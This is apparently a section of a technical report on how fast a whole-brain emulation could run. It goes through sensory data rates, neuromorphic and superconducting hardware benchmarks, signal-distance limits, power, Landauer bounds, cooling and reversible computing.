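Allowing as much again for hearing, touch, balance and the other senses gives 160 megabytes per second. The firing rate and the allowance for the other senses are rough assumptions, but the conclusion hardly depends on them:

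| | Normal speed | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All the senses | 160 megabytes per second | 160 terabytes per second |
| Synapses in the event-driven brain model | 11 petabytes per second | 11 billion terabytes per second |

The brain model moves about 70 million times as much data as the senses deliver. Even at a million times normal speed, about 50 H100s have enough memory bandwidth for the sensory data. A higher estimate of the model's memory traffic, which Sandberg and Bostrom attribute to Fiala, is 256 petabytes per second at normal speed. It assumes that the program updates every synapse 100 times a second, and it would make the senses' share even smaller.

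Timing is a more serious problem than the amount of data. At a million times normal speed, 30 frames per second become 30 million, which leaves 33 nanoseconds for each. Even the worm's body in BAAIWorm couldn't run that fast on a graphics processor, because reading the processor's nearest cache once takes about that long. This is true even though an H100 could in principle do about 1,300 operations in that time for each of the body's 3,341 tetrahedra. Touch is harder than sight, because Sandberg and Bostrom say that realistic touch may need thousands of updates a second, which would leave less than a nanosecond for each.

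### An outside second lasts 11.6 days

A fast emulation could have a camera and microphone in the ordinary world, but they would be almost useless for conversation. At a million times normal speed, one outside second lasts 11.6 days for the emulation. A camera taking 60 pictures a second would deliver a new one every 4.6 hours of experience. A half-second word would last nearly six days, and a ten-minute phone call would last 19 years.

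A faster camera would help only up to a point. To give the emulation ordinary moving pictures, the camera would need exposures a million times shorter than usual, so each would collect a millionth of the light. A scene in full sunlight would look about as dim as one under a full moon.

Virtual surroundings that run as fast as the brain avoid these problems, but anyone else in them must run at a similar speed, or conversation would be impossible.

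The other choice is to wait. An emulation doesn't have to experience the wait, because the computer can save its state, stop, and resume when an answer arrives. The emulation could also slow down to talk to people. Pausing and slowing down both reduce its average speed. For example, if an emulation repeatedly thinks for a subjective year, which takes 32 seconds, and then stops for a day while a laboratory runs an experiment, it experiences about one year per day, so its average speedup is only about 365.

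### Working with slow computers

The 2011 essay that proposed a cortex built from memristors also considered how a mind running on it could use ordinary computers. To that mind, a gigahertz processor would seem to run at a kilohertz, and a simple program that compiles in half a minute would seem to take a year. The essay placed the mind in a dark, empty room with a text terminal, because graphics processors couldn't draw the 60 million frames a second that a visual world would need.

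Engineering and scientific computing would seem very slow to the mind, so the essay concluded that it would do better to read and write. A fast internet connection would seem like an early-1990s modem, which is fast enough for text. If the mind wrote one book per year of experience, it would finish one every 30 seconds. In the essay's scenario, it uses these books to influence billions of people.

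Some readers thought the dark room was unnecessary. One raised the good objection that the technology needed for such a massively parallel brain would also allow massively parallel graphics processors, and that the work of drawing a scene divides easily into independent pieces. In the essay, the mind also has a virtual childhood in which people control many of the characters, which would work only if the mind ran at close to normal speed.

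Readers also argued about programming. If a fraction w of a person's work consists of waiting for machines that don't get any faster, and the person's own thinking speeds up by a factor s, then the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

When s is a million, someone who spends 10% of the time waiting works only about ten times faster, and someone who spends 1% waiting works about 100 times faster. To get even half of the million-fold speedup, waiting could take up no more than a millionth of the original working time, or about half a minute per year.

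One reader suggested splitting a large project into a hundred pieces and compiling them all at once, which he thought could raise a tenfold speedup to a thousandfold. The essay's author replied that the programmer would spend a year on other things before the first piece compiled, and would forget how it worked. He suggested writing a massively parallel compiler first. The reader agreed, and noted that even if writing it took 100,000 years of experience, only about a month would pass in the outside world.

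Commenters also discussed loneliness. One thought that dealing with other people while running that fast could drive someone insane, while another doubted that the slowness of the world would bother a fast mind. A virtual world shared with other fast emulations would at least provide company.

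## Fast hardware: artificial neurons that outpace living ones

Some electronic neurons already run much faster than living ones. Engineers call hardware built around artificial neurons and synapses neuromorphic. Its top speed depends largely on whether many neurons share a processor or each has its own circuit. In the experiments below, networks on shared processors ran up to about 80 times faster than living neurons. A series of analogue chips from Heidelberg University, which give each neuron its own circuit, runs about 1,000 or more times faster than living neurons.

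### A square millimetre of cortex

Groups that build fast simulators often test them on the same model, a network representing the cortex under one square millimetre of surface. It has 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain, and roughly 300 million synapses of fixed strength.

*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes running this network faster than real time on a conventional compute node. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), Lindqvist and Podobas ran it 25% faster than real time on a single FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues hold the record. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), they reached 22.7 times real time on four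 Graphcore IPUs, processors designed for machine learning. The table combines their list of earlier results with one from *NeuroRing* (2026).

| Hardware | Speed relative to life | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small ARM processors | 1 | 601 nanojoules |
| One FPGA | 1.3 | 21 nanojoules |
| Ordinary server processors | 1.9 | 480 nanojoules |
| One graphics processor | 3.7 | 74 nanojoules |
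| 432 FPGAs | 4 | 783 nanojoules |
| 35 FPGAs | 20 | 48 nanojoules |
| Four IPUs | 22.7 | 13 nanojoules |

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one synapse. The energy figures are only roughly comparable because the IPU figure covers just the processors, while the figure for the 35 FPGAs includes external memory and other parts of the boards. At 13 nanojoules per event, 170 trillion synapses receiving one spike a second would use about 2.2 megawatts at normal speed.

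The IPUs are fast because each of their 5,888 cores has its own small memory of 624 kilobytes. A core can read any part of it in six clock cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds, compared with about 30 nanoseconds for the nearest cache on Nvidia's A100. The program stores synapse strengths as 32-bit numbers. Cutting them to 16 bits still gave statistically correct activity but didn't make the program faster.

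Doubling the number of IPUs to eight reduced the speed to at most 15.6 times real time. With four IPUs, each thread has an average of 2.7 active synapses to process in each 0.1-millisecond step, so there is very little work left to divide. The busiest thread has at least several times that number, and the others have to wait for it.

Schöfmann and colleagues say that modellers hope for a speedup of 100. This design can't reach a million, because each step would have to finish in less than a fifth of an IPU clock cycle. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would also need about 2.3 million IPUs, and spikes would have to travel much further between them.

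### A fly's brain on twelve chips

The cortical model's connections are random, within rules about which groups of neurons connect. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, instead used the measured wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They combined synapses that join the same two neurons, leaving 15 million connections.

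Loihi 2 is a research chip from Intel with 120 usable cores, each of which stores synapses in its own memory and updates many neurons. The model of the fly's brain fit on 12 chips. To test the model, the team stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and compared the firing rates of the neurons downstream with those in an ordinary simulation.

One second of the fly's brain activity took 53.76 milliseconds in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and 12.40 milliseconds in steps of 1 millisecond. These are speedups of about 19 and 81. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in this experiment, and the average firing rate across the whole brain was 0.1 spikes a second. The team then made all the neurons fire at a chosen background rate:

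| Spikes per neuron per second | Speedup with 0.1-millisecond steps | Speedup with 1-millisecond steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Most of the advantage over a living brain disappears at the one to five spikes a second typical of cortex. Wang and colleagues report running times but not energy use.

They also had to simplify the synapses. Every connection has the same delay, and each strength is a 9-bit integer from −256 to 255. The strengths of 1,091 connections, or 0.007% of the total, fell outside this range, so the team capped them, which noticeably raised the firing rates of some neurons.

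The brain fit onto 12 chips only because its connections were compressed. If 50 neurons connect to the same target with the same strength, the chip stores one entry that all 50 share. This reduced the most entries any neuron needed from 10,356 to 165. The compression works only while connection strengths stay fixed, so a version of the fly brain that could learn would need more memory.

### Circuits that follow the equations

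Both of these systems calculate each neuron's next state in steps. An analogue neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage changes continuously, in the same way as a living neuron's. The best-known chips of this kind are the BrainScaleS series from Heidelberg University.

In these chips, the voltage across a capacitor represents the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Input currents charge the capacitor and a leak drains it. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* gives the equation for the simplest version:

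C dV/dt = −g(V − V_leak) + I

Here C is the capacitance, g is the conductance of the leak, V_leak is the voltage at rest and I is the input current. After a disturbance, the voltage returns to rest with a time constant of C/g. For example, a living neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A circuit with 1 picofarad and 100 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 microseconds, so it goes through the same changes a thousand times faster.

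In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) point out that the chip's currents and voltages obey this equation, so the chip never has to solve it. Each synapse also stores its own strength in 6 bits of memory, so no processor has to fetch it when a spike arrives. Six bits give 64 levels, more than the 24 to 26 synapse sizes that the rat hippocampus studies could distinguish.

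Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2016) say in *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* that the speedup doesn't depend on the network's size or activity, because every neuron and synapse works at the same time. On Loihi 2, the speedup depended heavily on activity. Analogue neurons don't slow down when more of them fire, though communication between chips can still cause problems.

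The high speed was partly a side effect of saving space. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the designers used small capacitors to fit as many neurons as possible on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are normally cut. They also ran the transistors at fairly high currents to make them more precise. Small capacitors and large currents both shorten the time constant, which makes the neurons faster.

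Published speeds for the first generation of BrainScaleS differ. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of living neurons, with up to 180,000 neurons and 40 million synapses on a wafer. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* gives 10,000 times as the target, and the review *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* gives up to 100,000 times. The second generation runs about 1,000 times as fast as living neurons, a speed Friedmann and colleagues chose for their prototype to simplify calibration. One BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in all.

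No two transistors are manufactured exactly alike, so each neuron circuit has 24 adjustable analogue settings for calibration. An emulation would also need these settings to make the circuit behave like a particular living neuron, which is possible only if the circuit's equation describes that neuron well enough. A programmer can add an ion channel to a simulation by changing the code, but adding one to an analogue chip may require designing a new circuit.

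### The area of 170 trillion synapses

A processor can update many neurons in turn, so a slower simulation can use fewer processors. Analogue circuits can't be shared this way. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) note in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* that the network can therefore never have more neurons and synapses than the hardware has circuits. Even a synapse that receives only one spike a second occupies its own circuit all the time.

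Friedmann and colleagues give the area of a synapse in their BrainScaleS-2 prototype as 94 square micrometres. It contains 205 transistors, including the circuit that measures spike timing for learning. For the whole brain,

170 trillion × 94 square micrometres ≈ 16,000 square metres

of silicon, or a little over two football pitches. That would take about 230,000 wafers of the usual 300-millimetre size, even if every part of every wafer worked. It doesn't include the neurons, the processors on the chips or the wiring between them. Counted in whole chips, 170 trillion synapses need 1.3 billion.

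Digital synapses can be much smaller. *MorphIC* (2019) lists the synapse densities of several digital neuromorphic chips, which convert to the areas per synapse below. These areas include the rest of the chip except its outer connections, unlike the BrainScaleS-2 figure.

| Chip | Bits of strength | Area per synapse | Area for 170 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 prototype | 6 | 94 square micrometres | 16,000 square metres |
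| Intel's first Loihi | 9 | 3.5 square micrometres | 600 square metres |
| IBM's TrueNorth | 1 | 1.5 square micrometres | 250 square metres |
| MorphIC | 1 | 1.4 square micrometres | 230 square metres |

The digital synapses are smaller because they are essentially entries in a memory. Simulating them therefore requires the shared processors and memory reads that limit the speed of digital simulations.

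Newer manufacturing would shrink the digital chips further, but Heinemann and Schemmel say the analogue part of BrainScaleS-2 benefits much less. They propose building larger systems from many small chips, so that designers can use a newer process for the digital parts and an older one for the analogue parts.

Flexible wiring also takes up area. In BrainScaleS-2, up to 64 sending neurons share the line that feeds a row of synapses, and each synapse stores a 6-bit address that selects one of them. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) compares this with the shorter addresses of the first generation. The longer address lets networks use more of the synapse circuits, especially when the networks are sparse, but each synapse needs two more memory cells and two more comparators. A human neuron connects to perhaps 2,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons.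 With wiring this sparse, many of the synapse circuits on such a chip might go unused. The estimate of 16,000 square metres assumes that every circuit is used.

Neurons with many inputs are another difficulty. Each neuron circuit on a BrainScaleS-2 chip has 256 synapses, and the chip can join several circuits into one neuron. The cortical model averages 3,880 synapses per neuron, so an average neuron needs 16 circuits. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the model, which covers one square millimetre of cortex, would need more than 2,000 chips.

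### Delays and learning

The largest BrainScaleS-2 system so far is much smaller than that. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a rack unit with room for 24 chips, which would give it about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. In a four-chip prototype, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another through three FPGAs.

Spikes take 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips, which is 0.9 to 1.3 milliseconds of the network's own time when it runs a thousand times faster than a living brain. Many connections in a brain have delays at least that long, but the shortest in the cortical model is 0.1 milliseconds, so neurons joined by such short-delay connections would have to be on the same chip. At a million times the speed of a living brain, spikes between chips would arrive about a second late. In simulation, Heinemann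 and Schemmel's direct links between chips take about 16 nanoseconds per hop, which would be 16 milliseconds at a million-fold speedup, still too slow for many connections.

A digital simulation can pause for a late message, but analogue neurons keep running. Heinemann and Schemmel expect to drop spikes that are delayed by heavy traffic, since synapses in a living brain are unreliable too. An analogue emulation also couldn't pause while it waited for an answer from the outside world.

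The FPGAs also use most of the power. Twenty-four of them draw about 400 watts, which Ilmberger and Schemmel say is more than ten times what the neuromorphic chips use, so each chip uses less than about 1.7 watts. If every synapse receives one spike per second of the network's time, a chip handles 131 million synaptic events per real second and uses less than 13 nanojoules for each. This rough upper limit falls to 1.3 nanojoules at ten spikes per second.

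The synapses on BrainScaleS-2 share two on-chip processors for learning. A sensor in each synapse measures the time between the spikes of its two neurons, and the processors read the sensors and calculate new synapse strengths in software. This lets researchers try different learning rules without redesigning the chip. But at a million-fold speedup the processors would have to do the same work a thousand times faster than they do now, or the chip would need far more of them.

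Shortening the neuron's own time constant another thousandfold would be fairly easy in theory, since a capacitance of 1 picofarad and a leak conductance of 100 microsiemens give 10 nanoseconds. The problem is the surrounding circuits, because a synapse in the prototype delivers its input as a current pulse that typically lasts 4 nanoseconds. At a million times the speed of life, this would be 4 milliseconds of the network's time, several times longer than a nerve impulse.

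### Neurons that fire in picoseconds

Superconducting circuits are much faster. A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough, and a Josephson junction is a weak link in a superconducting circuit. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) explains that the junction produces a short voltage pulse when the current through it exceeds a threshold, much as a neuron fires.

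*Josephson junction simulation of neurons* (2010) proposed an artificial neuron built from Josephson junctions. In simulations, its spikes lasted about 50 picoseconds, while a living neuron's last about a millisecond, or 20 million times longer. The paper describes its speed estimates as crude, but they are well above a millionfold speedup.

In *Synchronization dynamics on the picosecond timescale in coupled Josephson junction neurons*, Segall, LeGro and colleagues (2016) built and tested a circuit of two such neurons, each exciting the other. The pair fired together, alternately or out of step, depending on the delay and strength of the connections between them. Each spike used about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly a billionth of what the IPUs use for one synaptic event. This comparison overstates the superconducting circuit's advantage, because each spike reaches only one target and the figure probably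 excludes the energy used for refrigeration.

The team calculated that the circuit found these patterns more than 70,000 times faster than conventional digital methods. This speedup is relative to a computer and doesn't directly measure how the circuit compares with a brain. The same caution applies to the results in *Syn2Logic* (Podobas, 2026), which reports a hardware model of the worm *C. elegans* that runs between 392 and 143,971 times faster than leading simulators.

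Even so, the short pulses show that a single component can be fast enough for a million-fold speedup. The brain's other processes would have to speed up by the same factor. A membrane time constant would have to drop from 10 milliseconds to 10 nanoseconds, a synapse's recovery time from half a second to half a microsecond, and the delay along an axon from 5 milliseconds to 5 nanoseconds, which limits how far apart the neurons can be. The experimenters adjusted the connections in the two-neuron circuit, but reproducing a person's brain would take billions of such neurons, with trillions of synapses that adjust themselves.

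*Single Flux Quantum Based Ultrahigh Speed Spiking Neuromorphic Processor Architecture* (2018) acknowledges that circuits that imitate neurons are practical only if manufacturers can make many of them reliably and connect them to each other. *A Power Efficient Artificial Neuron Using Superconducting Nanowires* (2019) proposes replacing the junctions with very thin superconducting wires, partly so that one neuron can drive more targets.

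Lasers can also act as neurons, by emitting a pulse of light lasting a nanosecond or less once they have received enough input. Light can carry many signals at once, but optical parts are hard to make much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which is around a micrometre, and most are much larger. Even if each synapse needed only one part covering 10 square micrometres, 170 trillion synapses would cover 1,700 square metres.

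## Physical theory: distance, density and heat at a million-fold speed

Some superconducting and optical parts already switch fast enough for a million-fold speedup. A machine built from trillions of such parts would also have to carry signals between them in time and get rid of the heat they produce.

### Nerve fibres and circuit boards

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the hardware cost of an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A brain does most of its work in parallel, so an emulation can run about twice as fast on twice as much hardware. This stops working at some speed because some steps have to happen in sequence. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed.

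For his estimate in the chapter *Scales*, Hanson compares signal speeds in nerve fibres and circuit boards. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Circuit boards are therefore about 1.25 million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest, which Hanson rounds to a range of one million to 300 million.

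The other comparison concerns how long it takes to work out whether a neuron fires. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If a program could emulate a firing in 10,000 switching times, it would take 15 nanoseconds, a speedup of about 1.3 million. Hanson points out that quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, and concludes that a speedup of at least a million seems feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

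The 1.5-picosecond figure is the weak point, because a processor's clock tick has to leave time for a signal to pass through a whole chain of transistors. On an H100, a tick lasts about half a nanosecond. At that rate, 10,000 ticks take 5 microseconds, and the speedup falls to 4,000. A speedup of a million would allow only about 40 ticks for each neuron's reaction.

Simulating a 20-millisecond reaction also takes 200 steps if each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, and at a million times normal speed each step must finish in 0.1 nanoseconds. Even the fastest transistors could switch only about 67 times in a row in that time, perhaps enough for one multiplication and one addition. So a million-fold speedup looks closer to the most that electronics could achieve with this method than to one that is easy to reach.

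According to Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, each 1% increase in speed above the top cheap speed adds more than 1% to the cost. The cost approaches infinity at some maximum speed, which he puts at perhaps a billion times human speed.

### How wide the machine can be

The ratio of signal speeds also limits the machine's size. Suppose a fibre carries signals at speed v, and the emulation runs s times faster than life. To keep the same timing, the machine must deliver each signal s times sooner. If its signals travel at half the speed of light, c/2, the machine can be wider than the brain by a factor of at most

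(c/2) ÷ (v × s)

The table applies this to a brain 15 centimetres wide with a volume of 1.2 litres, at a million times normal speed.

| Fibre speed to match | Times wider than a brain | Width | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 metres per second | 1.25 | 19 centimetres | 2.3 litres |
| 10 metres per second | 15 | 2.3 metres | 4 cubic metres |
| 1 metre per second | 150 | 23 metres | 4,000 cubic metres |
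| 0.5 metres per second | 300 | 45 metres | 32,000 cubic metres |

The fastest fibres mostly run between the spinal cord and the muscles or sense organs. Most long connections within the brain are slower, often carrying signals at 1 to 10 metres per second, and a designer could give the few fast ones unusually short routes. A machine a few metres wide is therefore more plausible than the first row suggests. But these widths assume straight wires and no delay in the electronics at either end, so a real machine would need to be somewhat smaller.

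Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses a similar measure to compare computers of different sizes:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

A higher S means that more cycles pass while one part of the system waits for another. For a human brain, he uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle of one millisecond, which gives an S of 1. A 1999 microprocessor had an S of 0.01 or less, and the internet had an S of about 3. An emulation running at a million times normal speed has a cycle of one nanosecond. If its signals travel at half the speed of light, it has an S of 1 when it is 0.15 metres long.

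He allows much longer delays across the mind as a whole, because it acts over hundreds of milliseconds. He calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, the limit at a million times normal speed is 30 metres.

Similar limits apply between minds. Hanson estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within 15 metres.

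### Which signals have to arrive on time

The next table shows how far a signal can travel in various intervals of brain time when the emulation runs a million times faster than a living brain.

| Interval in the brain | Time allowed | Distance at the speed of light | Distance at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds (one simulation step) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 centimetres | 1.5 centimetres |
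| 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond | 30 centimetres | 15 centimetres |
| 10 milliseconds | 10 nanoseconds | 3 metres | 1.5 metres |
| 100 milliseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 30 metres | 15 metres |

If every processor had to receive a signal from every other before starting the next step, the first row would apply, and the machine could be at most 3 centimetres wide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes this kind of synchronisation for its cluster of H100s.

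A brain has no such steps, though. Programmers choose short steps to keep the calculated voltages accurate. CerebroSim already uses the time that spikes spend travelling, and a fast emulation could too. Suppose two neurons are 10 centimetres apart and the fibre between them carries signals at 10 metres per second. A spike takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, so the second neuron's processor can compute 100 steps before anything the first neuron does now could affect it. In the machine 2.3 metres wide, the two neurons are 1.5 metres apart, and the signal takes exactly the 10 nanoseconds allowed at a million-fold speed.

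Neurons that affect each other sooner are generally closer together, and a machine laid out like a brain would keep them close. Electrical synapses, which pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, join cells that touch. Each processor would therefore need to synchronise only with its neighbours, and the 3-centimetre limit would apply only to small groups of closely connected neurons. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, proposes much the same arrangement for large computers, with subsystems that synchronise internally and exchange messages on slower timescales.

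Some brain circuits are far more precise than a millisecond. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy mentions neurons in the owl's hearing system that detect timing differences of under 10 microseconds. At a million times normal speed, 10 microseconds becomes 10 picoseconds, in which light travels 3 millimetres. A digital machine could attach an exact time to each spike and hold any that arrive early until that time. Analogue neurons react to a spike when it arrives, so their wiring would need the right delays built in.

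Present computer networks are much slower than these distances require. One hop across a supercomputer network takes a microsecond, long enough for a signal to travel 150 metres along a wire. Most of the delay comes from the electronics, which a purpose-built machine could simplify.

### From 3 terawatts to 29 kilowatts

The event-driven emulation needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s at a million times normal speed. An H100 does up to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ suitable operations a second and uses up to 700 watts, so the power needed is

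6 × 10²³ ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁴) × 700 watts ≈ 3.2 terawatts

That is close to the average output of all the world's power stations. It assumes that 4.6 billion H100s run at full speed, and it leaves out the network and cooling. Each chip has about 8 square centimetres of silicon. Stacked with no gaps, the chips would form a cube about 14 metres on a side, which is too big for the machine that matches fibres that conduct at 10 metres per second.

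A living brain uses about 20 watts. A machine with the same efficiency would use 20 megawatts at a million times normal speed, about as much as a large supercomputer. The H100s need 160,000 times as much power, partly because they have to calculate the behavior of ion channels, which in a brain happens physically.

Physics allows much less than 20 megawatts. The Landauer limit of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at body temperature comes from the formula kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The total for an emulation depends on how many bits each operation erases. A calculation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one must erase at least 16 bits. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites an estimate that the most efficient current designs for multiplying two n-bit numbers erase 8n² bits, or 2,048 for 16-bit numbers. If every operation is a multiplication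 of that kind, the minimum is

6 × 10²³ × 2,048 × 3 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.7 megawatts

With only 16 bits erased per operation, it is 29 kilowatts.

Real computers run far from thermal equilibrium, as *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* emphasises, and release much more heat than the minimum. According to the Open Philanthropy report, present chips use 100,000 to a million times the Landauer limit for each bit they erase. Conventional chips may stop improving somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 times the limit.

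Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. A memory element holds a bit by keeping it behind an energy barrier, and Sandberg says the chance that heat will push the bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, this factor is one half, which is useless for storage. If it is one electronvolt high, about 54 times higher, the factor is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. Some writers therefore treat one electronvolt as the energy needed in practice to erase a bit quickly and reliably.

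The table compares these assumptions. The last two columns show the heat per cubic centimetre in the machines that match fibres that conduct at 120 and 10 metres per second.

| Assumption | Power | In 2.3 litres | In 4 cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at full speed | 3.2 terawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 800 kilowatts |
| 1,000 times the Landauer limit, 2,048 bits per operation | 3.7 gigawatts | 1.6 megawatts | 900 watts |
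| One electronvolt per bit, 2,048 bits per operation | 200 megawatts | 84 kilowatts | 49 watts |
| As efficient as a brain | 20 megawatts | 8.5 kilowatts | 5 watts |
| Landauer limit, 2,048 bits per operation | 3.7 megawatts | 1.6 kilowatts | 0.9 watts |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits per operation | 29 kilowatts | 12 watts | 0.007 watts |

Digital arithmetic erases so many bits that a conventional machine would probably use more power than one as efficient as a brain. Analogue circuits might use less power. The Open Philanthropy report cites an estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit and 4 to 8 in an analogue one.

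People disagree about whether a machine could be much more energy-efficient than the brain. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues against an earlier essay that rated the brain's energy efficiency very highly. The Open Philanthropy report supports the critic on one point, since a typical spike in the cortex releases at least 10 billion times kT but carries about one bit. The usual reply is that a spike also has to carry that bit a long way, which takes energy in a computer's wires too. This is a fair point about the energy used by known kinds of wiring, but it doesn't show that the brain is near a thermodynamic limit.

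### Getting 20 megawatts out of two litres

A machine as efficient as a brain and small enough to match the fastest fibres would release 8.5 kilowatts in each cubic centimetre. Without cooling, it would warm by about 2,000 degrees a second if its material stored heat as well as water does. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that brief bursts of speed might be cheap because the hardware can absorb some heat. Warming by 50 degrees would take 25 milliseconds, during which the emulated person would experience about seven hours. The machine could then slow down and cool off.

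Running continuously would take a strong flow of coolant. Each cubic centimetre of water absorbs 4.2 joules per degree. If the water warms by 50 degrees on its way through, the machine needs

20 million ÷ (4.2 × 50) ≈ 95,000 cubic centimetres per second

or 95 litres a second. If channels take up half of a cube with a volume of 2.3 litres, the water has to move at about 11 metres per second. Hanson also expects cooling pipes to take up about half the volume of a city of emulations. He suggests that they might bring in a slurry of ice and carry away nearly boiling water. If half the slurry were ice, it would absorb almost three times as much heat as water that warms by 50 degrees, and the flow could fall to about 34 litres a second.

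The heat also has to get from the circuits into the water. If the machine consists of layers 0.2 millimetres apart, with channels between them, each layer produces about 170 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 86 for an H100. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease used water in narrow channels etched into silicon to remove 790 watts per square centimetre from a small test chip. Cooling alone therefore doesn't rule out 20 megawatts in 2.3 litres, but the machine would have more than 600 of these layers, and cooling them all would be far harder than cooling one chip. A machine of 4 cubic metres would produce 5 watts per cubic centimetre and be much easier to cool.

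A machine a few metres wide could not be cooled if it were built from H100s. Carrying away its 3.2 terawatts of heat with water that warms by 50 degrees would mean pumping 15,000 cubic metres a second through it, nearly the flow of the Mississippi.

Radiating the heat wouldn't work either. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest radius of a sphere that cools only by glowing:

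R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P is the heat produced per cubic metre. At 8.5 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, the sphere could have a radius of only about 3 millimetres, even at 3,600 kelvin, the temperature above which, according to the post, all molecular matter would melt.

### Computers built from molecules

In *Nanosystems* (1992), K. Eric Drexler analysed machines built with atomic precision, including computers. As Sandberg describes the designs, one stores each bit as either a hydrogen or a fluorine atom at a given place on a long carbon molecule. Including reading equipment and packing, it takes about 10 atoms per bit, which gives 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Another computes with tiny mechanical rods that switch in about a nanosecond.

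A switching time of one nanosecond is too slow for a million-fold speedup. It corresponds to a millisecond of brain time, so only 20 switchings in a row fit within a neuron's 20-millisecond reaction. Signals in the rods also can't travel faster than sound, which moves through diamond at about 17 kilometres per second. That is only 142 times faster than the quickest nerve fibres, so a purely mechanical emulation running a million times faster than a living brain would have to be about 20 micrometres wide. Electrical or optical links could carry the long-distance signals, but the mechanical logic would still be too slow.

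Sandberg expects that molecular parts using electromagnetic forces will switch in picoseconds. Molecules can switch at most about 10¹⁵ times a second, because at higher rates the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds and the parts break up. Heat becomes a problem at much lower rates. In Sandberg's example, a cubic centimetre holding 10¹² bits that each switch 10¹⁵ times a second releases 2.8 megawatts at the Landauer limit, enough to vaporise it, even though this memory is five billion times less dense than the one made from carbon chains.

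### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by keeping enough information to undo each operation. If a machine adds 7 and 5 and keeps only the 12, it has lost the original numbers. If it also keeps the 5, it can recover the 7, so it has erased nothing.

The leftover numbers would soon fill the memory, so the machine clears them by running the calculation backwards. Suppose it runs the emulation forward through one second of experience and saves 16 bits for each operation. It then copies the final state, runs backwards to clear the saved bits, and erases the old starting state. The state is at most 3.5 petabytes, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Erasing that many bits a million times per outside second releases about 84 watts of heat, compared with 29 kilowatts if the machine erased 16 bits after every operation.

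In return, the machine has to do twice as many operations in the same time and hold 1.2 exabytes of saved bits, over 300 times as much as the emulation itself. Schemes that go backwards more often need less memory, and Sandberg cites a proof that the extra memory can grow very slowly with the length of the calculation. He also notes that some erasing is unavoidable, because correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, and because the machine may be unable to undo input from the outside world.

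The bigger difficulty is friction in the hardware. A reversible circuit wastes less energy when it changes gradually, so running it at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation and a hundredth of the power. Sandberg calculates in his blog post that slowing a large computer to about 3% of full speed cuts its heat by a factor of 1,000. In a sphere of one kilometre radius with internal cooling pipes, this raises the share of the volume available for computing from under 1% to 86%.

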